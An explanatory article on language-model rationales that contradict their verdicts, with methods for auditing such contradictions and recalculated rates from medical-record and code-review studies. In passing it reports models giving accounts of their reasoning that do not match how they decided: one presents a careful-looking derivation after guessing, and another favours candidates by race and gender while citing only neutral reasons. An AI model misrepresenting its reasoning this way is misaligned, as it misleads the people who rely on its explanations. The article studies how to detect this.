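# Language-model rationales that contradict the verdict they accompany

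## What it means for a rationale to contradict its verdict

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by continuing the text it receives. People use these models to make judgments as well as to write, such as whether a medical record mentions a condition, whether a piece of code meets its specification, or whether an applicant deserves an interview. They usually ask the model for a verdict (the label, yes-or-no answer, preference or score it gives as its decision) and a rationale (the text it writes to justify that decision), and the two sometimes conflict.

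*Large Language Models in Medical Term Classification* (Zhang, Vemulapalli and colleagues, 2023) describes a rationale that contradicted its verdict. The researchers asked OpenAI's GPT-4 whether hospital discharge summaries showed mild cognitive impairment, a measurable decline in memory and thinking that stops short of dementia. For one patient, the model answered "Yes" and then wrote that the summary did not indicate any symptoms or signs of the condition, since the patient was awake, alert and oriented. The prompt had asked for concise reasons and warned that a response that did not follow from its reasoning would go to review.

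### How one output can disagree with itself

A language model writes one token at a time. According to Sebastian Raschka's *next token prediction*, a token can be a whole word, part of a word, a punctuation mark or a space. In the procedure described in *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), the network scores every token in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. A selection rule then picks either the most probable token or one drawn at random in proportion to its probability. The program adds that token to the text and repeats the calculation on the longer text. Each step computes P(wᵢ | w₍<ᵢ₎), the probability of token i given all the tokens before it, including the prompt and the model's own earlier output.

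A language model generates a verdict the same way it generates any other word. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, a prompt gives a film fan's opinion and ends where the sentiment label should go. The label is whichever of "positive" and "negative" has the higher probability as the next token. The model generates the rationale in the same way, and no separate component compares the finished rationale with the label.

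What connects the two is the order of writing. Call the prompt x, the verdict v and the rationale r. In a verdict-first output the model writes the verdict before the rationale, and the probability of the pair is

P(v, r | x) = P(v | x) × P(r | x, v).

In a reasoning-first output the rationale comes first, and the probability is

P(v, r | x) = P(r | x) × P(v | x, r).

Reading the earlier half can produce agreement only through the last factor in each line. A well-trained model will give a low probability to a paragraph of praise after the word "reject". That probability is still above zero, because the conversion from scores to probabilities leaves every token with some chance. A selection rule can throw out unlikely tokens, but it works on one token at a time and does not check whether the whole paragraph fits the label.

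Verdict-first and reasoning-first outputs are both common. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, asked models for a yes or no on whether code met its requirement, and then for an explanation. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) used prompts that told the model to think step by step before it answered. A rationale can have caused the verdict only if the model wrote it first, and even then it may not have.

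Some models also write a separate reasoning trace before the visible answer. The order of verdict and rationale in the answer then reveals less, because a reply that opens with "reject" may follow pages of reasoning. The trace can also disagree with the verdict or the visible rationale. *Is Long-to-Short a Free Lunch?* (2025) describes a model that guesses the answer in its trace and then presents the user with what looks like a careful derivation. In that case the verdict and visible rationale agree, but the trace and the rationale give different accounts of how the model reached the answer.

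### The implied verdict

A rationale's implied verdict is the verdict a reader would infer from the rationale alone, without seeing the stated verdict. A rationale contradicts its stated verdict when the implied verdict is clear and differs from the stated one. A rationale that is too vague or mixed to imply any verdict belongs to a separate category, unclear. Jin and Chen sort outputs into consistent, contradictory and unclear in this way.

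The idea that a rationale alone can imply a verdict predates current models. *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* (2020) tested whether people could predict the correct label from a rationale alone, where the rationale was an excerpt from the input. Zhang and colleagues came closer to the present definition when they inferred yes-or-no answers from GPT-4's written reasoning and called them "reasoning-based predictions". *READER* (2026), which presents a system for detecting machine-written text, checked whether verdicts can be recovered from rationales only because the rationales repeat the label. After the words "AI" and "human" were removed, a simple classifier could still recover the system's verdict from its rationale almost every time.

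That is one system on a task with two labels, and the verdict is not always so easy to infer from the rationale. A reader also needs to know the question. Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith (2020), in *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales*, trained one model to answer commonsense questions from the answer choices and a human-written rationale, and another that also saw the question. On one version of the dataset, seeing the question raised accuracy from about 69% to 81%. They also repeat an example from earlier work on deciding whether one sentence follows from another or conflicts with it. The rationale "A woman is not a person" could go with either label, depending on the sentences. So "from the rationale alone" has to mean that the reader cannot see the verdict but can see the question and the rule for deciding it.

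### One applicant, four outputs

An invented case shows where the definition is easy to apply and where it is hard. A firm advertises for a payroll clerk with three years' experience and a payroll certificate, to start in March, and asks a model to screen the applicants. One applicant has six years' experience and knows the firm's software, but she has no certificate, spent eleven months out of work and cannot start until May. The model must return "accept", meaning an interview, or "reject".

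| Output | Stated verdict | Rationale | Implied verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching pair | Reject | "The advert requires a payroll certificate and the applicant has none. She also cannot start until May." | Reject |
| Praise beside a rejection | Reject | "She has twice the experience the advert asks for and already knows our software. She would be a strong hire and we should interview her." | Accept |
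| Faults beside an acceptance | Accept | "No payroll certificate. Eleven months out of work. Cannot start until May." | Probably reject |
| Mixed rationale | Reject | "Her experience is well above the requirement, although she lacks the certificate. Much depends on what the team needs." | None |

Every fact in these rationales is true of the applicant. The outputs differ in which facts the model wrote down and whether it drew a conclusion from them.

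The praise that accompanies the rejection plainly contradicts it, because its last sentence, "We should interview her," is itself the opposite verdict.

The list of faults beside an acceptance contains no such sentence. Other considerations can outweigh the faults, although most readers would guess "reject" from the list, reasonably assuming that nobody lists only the faults of a person they mean to invite. Perhaps the model accepted the candidate because of the six years of experience and never mentioned them. The output would then be a poor explanation of a sensible decision, which is a different failing from a rationale that contradicts its verdict.

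If the certificate is compulsory, its absence makes the output a contradiction, whatever strengths the rationale left out. If the firm weighs everything together, unstated strengths could still justify the acceptance. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) gives an explicit rule of the compulsory kind to its auditor, the person or model that decides whether a rationale supports its verdict. The explanation for a "true" verdict on a grading criterion must support every required part, while a "false" verdict needs only one part that is missing, contradicted or insufficient. A rationale that admits a gap in a required part therefore cannot support a "true" verdict.

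The same rule makes a rationale that lists only strengths hard to classify when the verdict is "reject". One unmentioned failure could justify the rejection, so the strengths leave it unsupported without refuting it. The instructions in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* count such a rationale as inconsistent, along with vague ones and outright contradictions. This policy is sensible for someone who wants only well-supported grades, but it covers more than contradiction.

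A mixed rationale is the unclear case. Mentioning evidence on the other side does not make a rationale contradictory, and careful human referees often do it. Models do it too. *Support-Contra Asymmetry in LLM Explanations* (2025) compared the words that explanations cite with the words that simple, transparent classifiers rely on, and found that explanations of wrong predictions cited more evidence against the predicted label than explanations of right ones. The payroll example is unclear because its text ends without stating which side wins.

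### Two directions of conflict

With a yes-or-no decision, stated and implied verdicts can combine in four ways.

| | Implied verdict: accept | Implied verdict: reject |
|---|---|---|
| **Stated verdict: accept** | Agreement | YES-but-negative |
| **Stated verdict: reject** | NO-but-positive | Agreement |

The names follow Jin and Chen. NO-but-positive is a rejection whose rationale supports approval, like the praise beside "reject". YES-but-negative is an approval whose rationale supports rejection, like GPT-4's "Yes" for the alert and oriented patient. Unclear rationales are not in the table because they imply no verdict.

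The two directions cause different errors when software acts on the label and nobody reads the rationale. A NO-but-positive output leads the software to reject an applicant or block code that the rationale supports, while a YES-but-negative output leads it to accept something despite the faults the rationale describes. In Jin and Chen's results, the more common direction varied by model, so a check for only one direction could miss most of the conflicts in some systems.

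### What a contradiction is not

An output can be badly wrong without contradicting itself. Jin and Chen found that models often rejected correct code and gave rationales that supported the rejection. Of the 4,190 rationales for these false rejections, nearly half alleged a broad logic error, and about 14% relied on a requirement that was not in the specification. The equivalent in the payroll case would be a model that rejects the applicant for lacking a university degree the advert never mentions. The rationale would support the verdict, but both would be wrong. Comparing them would not reveal the error, because the comparison doesn't include the advert.

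A rationale can also contradict a correct verdict. *Can LLMs in Draft-Verify-Revise Pipelines Resolve Deictic Ambiguity?* (2026) reports a case in which GPT-5-mini had to say whether a grader's assessment was correct. The assessment was correct, but the model rejected the grader's claim in its rationale and then returned the verdict that the assessment was right.

A rationale can also contain a false statement and still match its verdict. One of Jin and Chen's examples is a function that should count the digits of a number but has a wrong value in the condition that ends its loop. The model correctly rejected the code, and its rationale was right that the function would give wrong results. But the rationale gave the cause as missing logic, while the benchmark labels the bug as a misused value. A programmer who followed that diagnosis might look for the wrong fix, but nothing in the rationale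 contradicts the rejection.

The last and most important confusion concerns faithfulness, the degree to which a rationale reports what produced the verdict. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) separate this from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. They warn that a convincing but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, for instance when a judge relies on it to predict whether someone will reoffend. They also want researchers to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, because every explanation is an approximation.

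A rationale can fit its verdict and still leave out a cause, as happened in a study of job screening. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) had models screen résumés that were identical except for signals of the candidate's race or gender. Although the prompts warned against bias, in one reasoning-first setting Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet still invited Black candidates and women at rates 10 to 11% higher. Karvonen and Marks read the model's reasoning for the 63 résumés on which the decision flipped with the demographic signal, and found no passage that acknowledged race or gender. Someone reading a single output would see only neutral reasons for the decision, and could detect the omission only by changing the signal and running the case again.

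A contradiction is still a sign of unfaithfulness, though a rationale can be unfaithful without contradicting its verdict. Jacovi and Goldberg list, among the field's working assumptions, that an interpretation is unfaithful if it leads to a different decision from the model's own. By this assumption, a rationale that implies "accept" beside a stated "reject" is unfaithful, at least as a full account of the rejection. It also fails as an explanation, since the applicant cannot tell what counted against her and the recruiter cannot tell whether to act on the rationale or the verdict.

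A rationale must therefore agree with its verdict to be a usable explanation, but agreement does not establish faithfulness. Wiegreffe and colleagues likewise describe the association between labels and rationales inside a model as necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) cites Parcalabescu and Frank's point that existing faithfulness tests can be seen as measuring whether a model's outputs are consistent with one another, not how the model works inside. Checking a rationale against its verdict is the simplest test of this kind. It can catch a model that praises the payroll applicant and rejects her, but it will pass a model that rejects her because of her name and cites the missing certificate.

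## How contradictions are detected and counted

Comparing one rationale with its verdict takes a few seconds. To get a contradiction rate, researchers repeat the comparison over hundreds or thousands of outputs, usually in five steps:

1. Collect the outputs and separate each verdict from its rationale. A short program, the parser, usually does this by searching for "yes" or "no" or by reading a named field.
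2. Decide whether the auditor receives the rationale alone or the verdict as well.
3. Have the auditor infer the implied verdict, or ask it directly whether the rationale supports the stated one.
4. Compare the two and label the output consistent, contradictory or unclear.
5. Divide the number of contradictions by the number of outputs that contain a rationale, and report both numbers.

Published studies make different choices along the way, and two rates with the same name may not be comparable.

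### Three kinds of auditor

People are the natural auditors, because the implied verdict is by definition what a reader would infer. They are also slow, and they disagree about borderline rationales, so a study needs at least two readers for some of the outputs and a measure of how well they agree. Raw agreement is a poor measure when contradictions are rare. If two readers each marked a random 3% of outputs as contradictory, they would still agree on 94% of all outputs. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

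κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For two such readers who agreed on 97% of outputs, kappa would be only about 0.48.

In Zhang and colleagues' study, three medical experts reviewed the discharge summaries to establish which patients had mild cognitive impairment. Zhang and colleagues do not say who read GPT-4's rationales and decided which verdict each one implied, or whether a second reader would have made the same decisions. The kappa they report measures agreement between GPT-4's verdicts and the patients' true status, not between readers of the rationales.

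A second language model is much cheaper, and most recent studies use one. Researchers usually give this auditor the verdict and the rationale together and ask whether they are consistent. *Is Long-to-Short a Free Lunch?* used GPT-4.1-mini, which received the question and a model's reasoning trace and final output, then returned either "IC" (inconsistent) or "CO" (consistent). With only two labels, the auditor had to put unclear cases under one or the other. It also ran at a temperature of 1.0, which leaves some randomness in the choice of each token, so the same case could get a different label on another run.

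Giving the auditor the verdict can bias how it reads the rationale. Someone who already knows that the answer was "reject" may read a vague paragraph as a case for rejection, and a model may do the same. An auditor that also has the original case can decide it independently and then mark the rationale down for disagreeing with that decision.

The alternative is to hide the verdict and have the auditor predict it. This method comes from research on simulatability, the degree to which an observer can predict a model's outputs. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, trained a small language model, T5, to predict another model's answers. During training they randomly removed either the question or the explanation, so that T5 learned to predict from the question alone, the explanation alone, or both. They scored an explanation by its effect on the prediction:

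effect = (1 if correct with question and explanation, else 0) − (1 if correct with question alone, else 0)

An effect of −1 means that T5 predicted the answer correctly without the explanation but incorrectly with it. One of the paper's examples asks when people buy more products. The recorded answer was "economic boom", but the human-written explanation was "being able to use", the wording of another option. The effect was −1 for both T5 and a human simulator. An auditor looking for contradictions would want to find pairs like this one.

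The prediction from the explanation alone is the closest of the three to an implied verdict. But T5 always returns an answer, so a wrong prediction may come from a contradiction, a vague explanation or a mistake by T5. A classifier used this way needs a "cannot tell" option. Hase and colleagues compared T5 with people, playing the simulator themselves in one experiment and collecting ratings from paid crowd workers in another.

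An auditor who cannot see the verdict may still predict it without using the rationale. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) asked language models to predict how a text classifier would label new texts, after showing them examples of its labels and explanations. The classifier had labelled half the test texts wrongly, so a model that always gave the true label would score 0.5. Even without examples or explanations, given only a task description and the class names, the models scored above 0.7 on several datasets, which required reproducing at least 40% of the classifier's errors. Adding explanations usually changed the predictions little, and the clearest gains came on texts with easily confused labels, such as anger and annoyance. Explicitly telling the models to simulate the classifier generally lowered their scores.

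The explanations in this experiment accompanied the examples, not the test texts, so it was not an audit of contradictions, but audits face the same risk. An auditor might receive the payroll applicant's file and the rationale, ignore the rationale, and report its own decision as the implied verdict. Wherever the auditor is right, every correct verdict will then look consistent and every wrong one contradictory, whatever the rationales contain. That would also invalidate any later comparison of whether the rationale or the verdict tends to be correct. A simple control is to run the auditor again on the case without the rationale. If its answers hardly change, the contradiction rate mostly reflects how often the two models disagree about the cases.

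### How two 2026 studies word the task

Jin and Chen used GPT-4o to audit five models acting as code reviewers, one of which was GPT-4o itself. They gave it each verdict with its rationale and told it to check only whether the two agreed, not whether the code was correct. It assigned each pair one of their three labels and recorded the direction of any contradiction. They also asked it for a confidence score and a short piece of evidence, which lets a person check a flagged case quickly.

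*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* used GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, to audit judge models that graded answers against a list of criteria. The auditor received the answer, the criterion, and the judge model's written critique and verdict. It returned only a label of "consistent" or not. For true-or-false verdicts, its task was to decide whether the critique "logically supports" the verdict.

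The study used a different prompt for scores from 0 to 10. The auditor had to accept any score that reasonably summarized the critique, allowing small variations. It also could not mark a pair inconsistent "only because you would grade the assistant answer differently". The auditor needs this rule because it has the answer and the criterion, so it could grade the answer again. The study's published rules for true-or-false verdicts contain no such sentence, although the auditor could make the same mistake there.

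| | Jin and Chen | *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* |
|---|---|---|
| Auditor | GPT-4o | GPT-OSS-120B |
| Auditor's input | Verdict and rationale | Answer, criterion, critique and verdict |
| Labels | Consistent, contradiction, unclear | Consistent, inconsistent |
| Vague rationale | Unclear | Inconsistent |
| Rule against judging the case again | Yes | Only in the published rules for 0–10 scores |
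| Check against human readers | None reported | None reported |

Neither study reports how often its auditor agreed with people. Jin and Chen discuss the risk of relying on GPT-4o to write extra software tests, but not the risk of relying on it as an auditor. In the grading study, GPT-OSS-120B was both the auditor and one of three models whose majority vote supplied the "correct" verdicts, so a systematic error in that model could distort both the accuracy and consistency figures.

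### What auditor errors do to the rate

Two numbers describe an auditor's errors. Sensitivity is the share of real contradictions that it flags. Specificity is the share of all other outputs that it correctly leaves alone. If p is the true contradiction rate, then

measured rate = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity).

An auditor that seems accurate can still overstate the rate of contradictions when they are rare. Suppose 300 of 10,000 outputs (3%) contain a contradiction, and the auditor has 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity. It flags 270 of the 300 real contradictions, but it also flags 5% of the other 9,700 outputs, which is 485. The total is 755, a measured rate of 7.55%, which is about two and a half times the true rate. Only about 36% of the flagged outputs are real contradictions.

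When contradictions are rare, specificity matters far more than sensitivity because false flags come from the much larger group of rationales that don't contradict their verdicts. Perfect sensitivity with the same specificity would raise the measured rate only to 7.85%, while perfect specificity with the same sensitivity would lower it to 2.7%.

Solving the formula for p corrects the measured rate:

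p = (measured rate − (1 − specificity)) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Here the correction gives (0.0755 − 0.05) / 0.85 = 0.03, the true rate. It works only if sensitivity and specificity add up to more than one, since otherwise the auditor is no better than guessing. The result is negative when the measured rate is lower than the auditor's false-flag rate, in which case either the data are compatible with no contradictions or the estimate of specificity is too low.

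The corrected rate is very sensitive to the auditor's estimated specificity. If specificity were 97% instead of 95%, a measured 7.55% would correspond to a true rate of 5.2%. At 93%, it would correspond to 0.7%. Suppose the auditor wrongly flags ten of 200 outputs that people have judged free of contradiction. Its estimated specificity is 95%, but with so small a sample the uncertainty range is roughly 91% to 97%, which includes both 93% and 97%. Reporting a rate of a few percent therefore requires a much larger human-checked sample or an auditor that almost never raises a false alarm.

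The check has to include outputs that the auditor did not flag. Reading only the flagged outputs, which Jin and Chen's evidence snippets make easy, would show that 36% of them are real contradictions but would not reveal the 30 that the auditor missed.

Comparisons between models are more reliable than absolute rates, provided the auditor has the same error rates on both. If one model's true rate is 3% and another's is 6%, the auditor in the example will report 7.55% and 10.1%. The order is right, but the second model's rate appears only about a third higher instead of double. If the auditor makes more mistakes on long rationales, a model that writes longer ones could get a higher measured rate without contradicting itself more often. The same problem affects comparisons of verdict-first and reasoning-first outputs, whose rationales may differ in length and style.

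Because neither of the 2026 studies gives a sensitivity or specificity, nobody can apply the correction to their published figures.

### Denominators

The contradiction rate depends on which verdicts are included in the denominator. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, one prompt produced ten contradictions among 87 discharge summaries, which the paper reports as 11.5%. All ten were "Yes" verdicts with a rationale that implied "No". The published precision (the share of "Yes" verdicts that were right) and recall (the share of real cases that received a "Yes") imply that GPT-4 answered "Yes" 51 times under this prompt, so the same ten contradictions make up almost 20% of the "Yes" verdicts. A clinic that acts only on positive answers would care more about the second figure.

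The same arithmetic shows a small discrepancy. Zhang and colleagues count ten contradictions, but the precision and recall after they replaced the stated verdicts with the implied ones imply 39 "Yes" answers, twelve fewer than before. The numbers agree for the other four prompts. Zhang and colleagues may have counted two unclear rationales as "No", but they don't explain the difference.

Some contradiction rates cover only a subset of a model's outputs. *Is Long-to-Short a Free Lunch?* reports self-disagreement, where the reasoning trace and the final output give different answers, at rates above 0.3 in two of its smallest models. These rates include only cases in which the model's answer had already changed when the researchers altered the setting or added a misleading hint, so they do not apply to all of the models' outputs.

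The contradiction rate also depends on the unit counted. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* counts criteria, and one answer may have many. If each criterion independently had a 3% chance of a contradiction, an answer with ten criteria would have a 26% chance of at least one. The study also divides by the number of criteria that the auditor "successfully audited", which could exclude outputs that broke the format. Those outputs may well contradict themselves more often than well-formed ones.

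Jin and Chen report their main results as counts, with no denominator. Readers can use these counts to compare two prompts on the same benchmark, but not to compare a benchmark of 40 tasks with one of several hundred.

### Other choices that move the rate

Those counts also pool contradictory and unclear rationales under the heading "inconsistent", which affects some models more than others. Adding up the published figures gives 61 contradictions among GPT-4o's 63 inconsistent rationales and 147 among Gemini 2.0 Flash's 313, assuming that both sets of figures cover the same outputs. Gemini therefore has about five times as many inconsistent rationales as GPT-4o, but only about two and a half times as many contradictions. The pooled count is reasonable for estimating how many rationales are unusable, but misleading as an estimate of how often a model's rationale contradicts its verdict.

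Some prompts ask for reasons only after a rejection. In the longest of the three prompts that Jin and Chen used, the model first answers yes or no, and explains itself and repairs the code only if the answer was no. Under such a prompt most approvals may have no rationale, so an approval can contradict its reasons only when the model lists faults without being asked. If 600 of 1,000 outputs are bare approvals, 400 are rejections with reasons, and 20 of those rejections contradict their reasons, the contradiction rate is 5% of the outputs with a rationale and 2% of all outputs. Neither figure covers contradictory approvals. An auditor that has to label the bare approvals might also call them unclear, which would inflate a count that combines unclear and contradictory outputs.

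Rationales often restate the verdict in words, as in "so the answer is yes". Researchers on simulatability call this label leakage. Hase and colleagues estimated that human explanations revealed the answer about 85% of the time in a dataset of commonsense questions and about 97% of the time in a dataset of sentence pairs. Judge models may learn to do this from their instructions. The grading study's prompt includes a sample output whose explanation ends "so the criteria was not met", followed by the verdict "false".

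Restating the verdict in the rationale can hide a contradiction. Suppose the rationale for the payroll applicant reads "No payroll certificate. Cannot start until May. So the answer is accept", and the verdict label is "accept". An auditor that relies on the last sentence will call the output consistent, while one that reads only the reasons will probably infer a rejection. The restated verdict can also conflict with the label when the reasons support either answer, which looks more like a slip in writing the label than a failure of argument. These two cases should be counted separately.

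In a second experiment, Poché and colleagues replaced class names such as "surgeon" with codes such as "Class_0", so that simulators would have to learn the classes from the examples and explanations. An uninformative explanation that only paired each code with its class name scored higher than every real explanation method. They note that removing the names from the explanations would not fully help, because synonyms could still give the class away, and they recommend including the uninformative explanation as a baseline in any test with hidden class names. For a contradiction audit, a practical approach is to cut the sentences that state the decision, have the auditor read what remains, and report the contradiction rate with and without those sentences.

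Hase and colleagues adjust for leakage by averaging the effect of explanations separately for those that leak and those that don't, then weighting the two averages equally. *Logical Satisfiability of Counterfactuals for Faithful Explanations in NLI* (2022) notes that very frequent leakage can overwhelm this adjustment. With 97% leakage, the other 3% of explanations determine half the score, so a few odd examples could decide it. Reporting a separate rate for each group, along with its size, would avoid the problem.

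Parsing errors can create contradictions where the model made none. If a model writes "No problems found, the code meets the requirement" and the parser takes the first word as the verdict, the program records a rejection with a favourable rationale. If the true contradiction rate is p and the parser reverses a share e of the verdicts at random, the apparent rate is p × (1 − e) + (1 − p) × e. For example, a true rate of 3% and a parser that reverses 1% of verdicts give an apparent rate of 3.9%, even with a perfect auditor. Asking the model for a separate verdict field reduces the risk, and reading the raw text of every flagged output catches most of the remaining errors.

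An auditor can make a similar mistake when a criterion describes a fault. In the grading study, one criterion is "fails to give the user accurate information", which a good answer should not meet. A judge model that praises the answer's accuracy and returns "true" has contradicted itself, although "true" looks like approval. The auditor has to apply the criterion as written, and the study's prompt for 0–10 scores includes that instruction.

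Scores are harder to audit than yes-or-no verdicts because they have no natural opposite. If a judge model gives an essay 8 out of 10 and its comments describe a 5, an auditor can infer a score from the comments alone and count a contradiction when the gap reaches a fixed size. This essay would count at a threshold of two points but not at four. The auditor can instead set a pass mark and count a contradiction when the score and the comments fall on opposite sides of it. However, a pass mark of 6 would flag a score of 6 beside comments worth 5 and miss a 10 beside comments worth 6. The rule in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, that the comments must not describe a "materially different degree of satisfaction", leaves the size of the gap to the auditor. Its consistency figures for scores and for true-or-false verdicts therefore rest on different standards, and the difference between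 them partly reflects the wording of the two prompts.

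## How often classification rationales contradict the label

Published contradiction rates for labelling tasks range from zero to about 12% of outputs, and one model can produce both extremes when researchers reword the question. Most of the figures come from Zhang and colleagues' 2023 study of GPT-4 on hospital records and Jin and Chen's 2026 audit of five models on short computer programs. Neither study reports every relevant count, but readers can calculate most of the missing ones from the published accuracy figures.

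### GPT-4 on hospital discharge summaries

Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-4 to judge, yes or no, whether 87 discharge summaries showed mild cognitive impairment and whether another 188 showed metastatic cancer, meaning cancer that has spread from where it began. Hospital billing codes record both conditions poorly, which is why a model that finds them in free text would be useful. The published recall figures are all multiples of 1/27 for impairment and 1/18 for cancer, so 27 of the 87 patients had impairment and 18 of the 188 had metastatic cancer.

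Each task used five prompts, and every prompt asked for a "Yes" or "No" and concise reasons. The verdict comes first in the sample outputs.

| Prompt | Wording | Impairment: contradictions in 87 | Cancer: contradictions in 188 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Plain request to "consider the possibility" of the condition | 10 (11.5%) | 7 (3.7%) |
| 2 | Addresses the model as a healthcare professional | 2 (2.3%) | 3 (1.6%) |
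| 3 | Addresses it as a specialist; "No" if there is no clear evidence | 0 | 3 (1.6%) |
| 4 | Asks for a comprehensive review and whether the condition was present at any stage | 4 (4.6%) | 15 (8.0%) |
| 5 | Defines the condition; "Yes" if the criteria are met | 10 (11.5%) | 18 (9.6%) |

Across all five prompts, the rationale contradicted the label in 26 of 435 outputs (6.0%) for impairment and 46 of 940 (4.9%) for cancer. The rate varied considerably with the prompt's wording. The same 87 summaries produced ten contradictions under prompt 1 and none under prompt 3, a gap that chance would rarely produce. The rates for individual prompts are still imprecise. A true rate anywhere from about 6% to 20% could plausibly give 10 contradictions in 87, and a true rate of 4% could give none.

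Each prompt changes several things at once, which makes it hard to tell which words made the difference. Prompts 3 and 5 both give a rule for "Yes" and a rule for "No", yet they are at opposite ends of the table. Prompt 3 is the only one that makes "No" the default when the evidence is unclear, which may have helped. Testing that would require adding only that default to prompt 5.

In nearly all the conflicts, the label was "Yes" but the rationale supported "No". For one patient who had recently had a stroke, GPT-4 answered "Yes" to cognitive impairment, then attributed the findings to the stroke and concluded that the patient's mental faculties were intact. Zhang and colleagues found that the reverse was less common.

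As with impairment under prompt 1, the share of contradictory rationales is much higher among the "Yes" verdicts alone. For cancer under prompt 5, the precision and recall imply that GPT-4 answered "Yes" 40 times. All 18 contradictions were among those answers, so 45% of the "Yes" verdicts came with a rationale that supported "No". Under prompt 4 the figure was 15 of 34, or 44%. The published rates, which cover all verdicts, are 9.6% for prompt 5 and 8.0% for prompt 4.

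### What happened when the researchers followed the rationale

Zhang and colleagues then replaced each contradicted verdict with the one its rationale implied and scored GPT-4 again. For impairment under prompt 1, kappa (agreement with the patients' true status) rose from 0.439 to 0.665. Under prompt 5 it rose from 0.569 to 0.737, and under prompt 3 it stayed the same because there were no contradicted verdicts to replace.

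A change in kappa reflects changes in the confusion counts. Under prompt 5 for impairment, the relabelling lowered recall from 0.889 (24 of the 27 patients) to 0.852 (23 of 27) and raised precision from 0.615 (24 of 39 "Yes" verdicts) to 0.793 (23 of 29).

| Impairment, prompt 5 | Stated verdicts | Implied verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Correct "Yes" | 24 | 23 |
| Wrong "Yes" | 15 | 6 |
| Wrong "No" | 3 | 4 |
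| Correct "No" | 45 | 54 |

Ten labels changed from "Yes" to "No". Nine of the changes were right, and one removed a correct diagnosis. The total matches the ten contradictions the study reports, and the kappa values calculated from these counts match the published ones.

The same method works for the other nine combinations of task and prompt.

| Task and prompt | Reported contradictions | Implied label changes | Changes that were right | Changes that were wrong |
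|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impairment 1 | 10 | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| Impairment 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Impairment 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Impairment 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Impairment 5 | 10 | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| Cancer 1 | 7 | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| Cancer 2 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Cancer 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Cancer 4 | 15 | 15 | 12 | 3 |
| Cancer 5 | 18 | 18 | 18 | 0 |
| Total | 72 | 80 | 74 | 6 |

Of the 80 changes, 74 corrected an error. Changing "Yes" verdicts to "No" at random would also have corrected some errors, because many of the "Yes" verdicts were wrong, but changing them on the basis of their rationales did far better. Under prompt 5 for cancer, 24 of the 40 "Yes" verdicts were wrong, so 18 picked at random would have included about 11 wrong ones. All 18 verdicts changed on the basis of their rationales were wrong.

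The first three cancer prompts have the same kind of discrepancy as impairment prompt 1, and in total the scores imply eight more changes than the study counts. If the extra changes were contradictions rather than unclear rationales scored as "No", the rate for cancer prompt 1 should be 5.3% instead of 3.7%.

One of the published kappa values also looks wrong. For cancer under prompt 4, the study reports a kappa of 0.782 after relabelling and calls this a notable improvement. But the precision, recall and F1 score (which combines the two) in the same row give a kappa of 0.61. That is still better than the 0.516 before relabelling, but the improvement is only about a third as large as reported. Following the rationale also did the most harm under prompt 4, where it removed three of the fifteen correct cancer diagnoses.

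Zhang and colleagues do not say whether the person who read the rationales already knew the true diagnosis. A reader who knew that a patient had no cancer might well interpret an ambiguous rationale as a "No", which would make the relabelling look more accurate than it was.

The study does not draw out how its relabelled results compare with GPT-4's first results on impairment, which appear to come from the same five prompts without the request for reasons. The errors over the 435 answers add up to 34 in those first runs, 73 when the prompts asked for reasons, and 47 after relabelling. Most of the difference is in the wrong "Yes" verdicts, which number 8, 59 and 32 respectively. Relabelling therefore recovered about two thirds of the accuracy that GPT-4 seems to have lost when asked for reasons. On these figures, someone who needed only the label would have done better not to ask for a rationale.

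That conclusion rests on one run per prompt of a 2023 model, and prompt 2 is an exception, with 10 errors when it asked for reasons and 12 when it did not. The study did not measure contradictions in its other models. It reports only accuracy for GPT-3.5, and Zhang and colleagues describe the two open models, Falcon and LLaMA 2, as accurate after further training but lacking any explanatory reasoning.

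### Five models as code reviewers

In a larger study, Jin and Chen took programming tasks from the public benchmarks HumanEval, MBPP and QuixBugs and paired a correct solution to each task with a faulty one. They asked five models whether the code met the written requirement. The models were GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, and two open models, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and Mistral Small 3.1 with 24 billion.

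One prompt asked only for a "Yes" or "No" verdict. The explain prompt asked for the verdict and then a short rationale. The full prompt, described earlier, asked for reasons and a repair only after a "No". GPT-4o audited only the outputs of the explain and full prompts.

Turning the study's counts into rates requires the number of outputs, which can be calculated from its error figures. GPT-4o wrongly rejected 43 correct HumanEval programs, or 26.2%, which implies 164 pairs. The same calculation gives 513 MBPP pairs for GPT-4o and 533 for Llama, and the other models' percentages also fit 533. Jin and Chen do not explain why GPT-4o has 20 fewer. QuixBugs has 40 pairs. At two outputs per pair, each model therefore produced 1,474 outputs per prompt, except GPT-4o, which produced 1,434.

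Some approvals under the full prompt may have no rationale, so the total number of rationales is uncertain. Dividing the number of contradictions by all outputs gives the lowest possible rate. Leaving out all approvals under the full prompt gives a higher rate, and the true rate should fall between the two.

| Model | "No" as share of all verdicts | Contradictions | Estimated contradiction rate |
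|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88% | 61 | 2.1–2.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 63% | 147 | 5.0–6.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 93% | 98 | 3.3–3.5% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 74% | 158 | 5.4–5.9% |

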